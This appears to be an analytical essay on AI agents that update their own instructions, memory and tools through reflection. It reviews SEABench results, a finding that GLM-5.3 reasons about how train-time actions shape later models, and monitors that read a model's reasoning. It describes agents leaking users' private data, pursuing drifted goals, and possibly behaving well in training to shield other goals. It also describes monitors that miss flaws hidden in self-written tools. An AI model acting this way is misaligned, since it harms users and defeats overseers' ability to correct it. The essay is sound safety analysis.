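*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. After each task, the agent received feedback on whether it had completed the task, but never on safety. It then reflected on the feedback and could update its instructions, memory or tools. Agents that had learned this way completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for copies that had not. But they also failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the copies failed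 none.

The comparison exaggerates the danger, because the researchers searched for sequences in which the learning agent failed and the other copy stayed safe. Across all the task versions they tried, the learning agent failed 32% of the time and the other copy 24%. The search influenced those figures too, but they give a better idea of the difference. Typical failures began with a sensible lesson. For example, one agent had usefully combined details from several sources for one task. It made this a rule for every task, and later passed private information to people who didn't need it.

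### Does reality correct values?

This drift bears on a long-standing argument in AI safety that learning from the world can make an agent more capable without improving its goals. If an agent wrongly believes that a function returns a sorted list, its program fails and it can find out why. A bad plan likewise makes a project go badly. But a wrong goal may not cause any failure that the agent would recognize. Suppose a support agent has come to care about closing tickets instead of solving customers' problems. It will learn faster ways to close tickets from experience, and each will be a success by its own standard.

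An agent that gets one bit of feedback from a month-long project improves slowly at such projects, whatever its goals are. Effective reflection would speed this up somewhat, so people would have less time to notice a bad goal while the agent was still easy to correct.

Das and colleagues' experiment nearly tests this argument, but they built in the asymmetry by giving feedback on completion and none on safety. Their results show that behaviour can get worse where feedback is missing, not that feedback about values would fail.

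Text is a good way to give such feedback. A low score shows the support agent only that something went wrong, but a manager can write, "You closed the ticket before she had her money back, so she'll have to call again." This gives the agent a norm, a correction and a reason, which it could also apply to cases that don't involve refunds.

Hübotter proposes using self-distillation to teach a model written principles that only the self-teacher sees. In a small experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained this way on prompts where principles should guide the answer. It then did about as well as GPT-5 on BullshitBench, which tests whether a model objects to nonsensical questions. The training prompts were quite different from the test, so the principles seem to have carried over. However, the test covers only one kind of behaviour and doesn't show whether the model would keep to a principle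 that lowered its reward.

Models have also learned a lot about what people approve of before this training begins, and a reminder can bring some of it back. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its stored strategies as reference material and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%.

The claim about beliefs is also too strong. Events correct a false belief only when they contradict its predictions, so the founders of a failed company may never learn why it failed.

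The remaining asymmetry comes mostly from who supplies the feedback. A compiler reports an error every time, and running it takes almost no effort. But a person has to notice when an agent breaks a norm and tell it, or train a model to do so, and the agent may then learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Feedback from people can also mislead the agent, as the customers' ratings did.

A review limited to what would have made the attempt succeed will keep the lesson about refunds. Testing the lesson, as TRACE does with its constraints, wouldn't remove it, because refunds do raise ratings. The review also needs to cover whether the shop would accept the behaviour, and someone other than the agent should probably help decide that.

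Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, may help replace some of this argument with measurements. It introduces a way to calculate which pressures in reinforcement learning make traits more or less common, including traits developers don't want.

### Models that consider their own training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, Apollo Research, October 2026) reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect later models. In transcripts of standard evaluations that did not mention training or future models, GLM-5.3 sometimes considered that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

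In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. But a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that training doesn't change those goals, then pursue them afterwards. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn reward. They urge developers to look for it during training and disclose it if they find it.

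A model that writes its own reviews could influence what it learns more directly, by leaving a habit out of the diagnosis. The finding about GLM-5.3 is a reason to have someone else check the reviews, especially on long projects, where few people will read the whole transcript. It doesn't show that any model has left a habit out in this way.

Written lessons at least make such checks possible, because an overseer can read a lesson before it is used in training and delete one like "refund anyone who complains" in a few seconds. Reading a model's reasoning also helps. Das and colleagues built a monitor that looked for unresolved risks in the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

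The monitor caught about 90% of the failures from changed instructions or memories, but only 55% of those from changed tools. One agent had written a tool that hid private details only when asked to, and its later reasoning could look harmless because the flaw was in the code. The method also needs reasoning that people can read. Das and colleagues had to exclude Grok 4.3 from this analysis because its full reasoning is encrypted.

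Readable reasoning can still be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, a model's reasoning about how it might be scored had become very elaborate in some scenarios, and researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

If an overseer's approval of a lesson becomes part of the reward, the model may learn to write lessons that overseers like. Overseers also can't tell from a lesson everything that training on it will change. In self-distillation, a sentence such as "check the refund policy first" can shift the probabilities of thousands of tokens, including ones that affect only tone or how often the model expresses doubt. An overseer who approves the lesson therefore still has to test the trained model.
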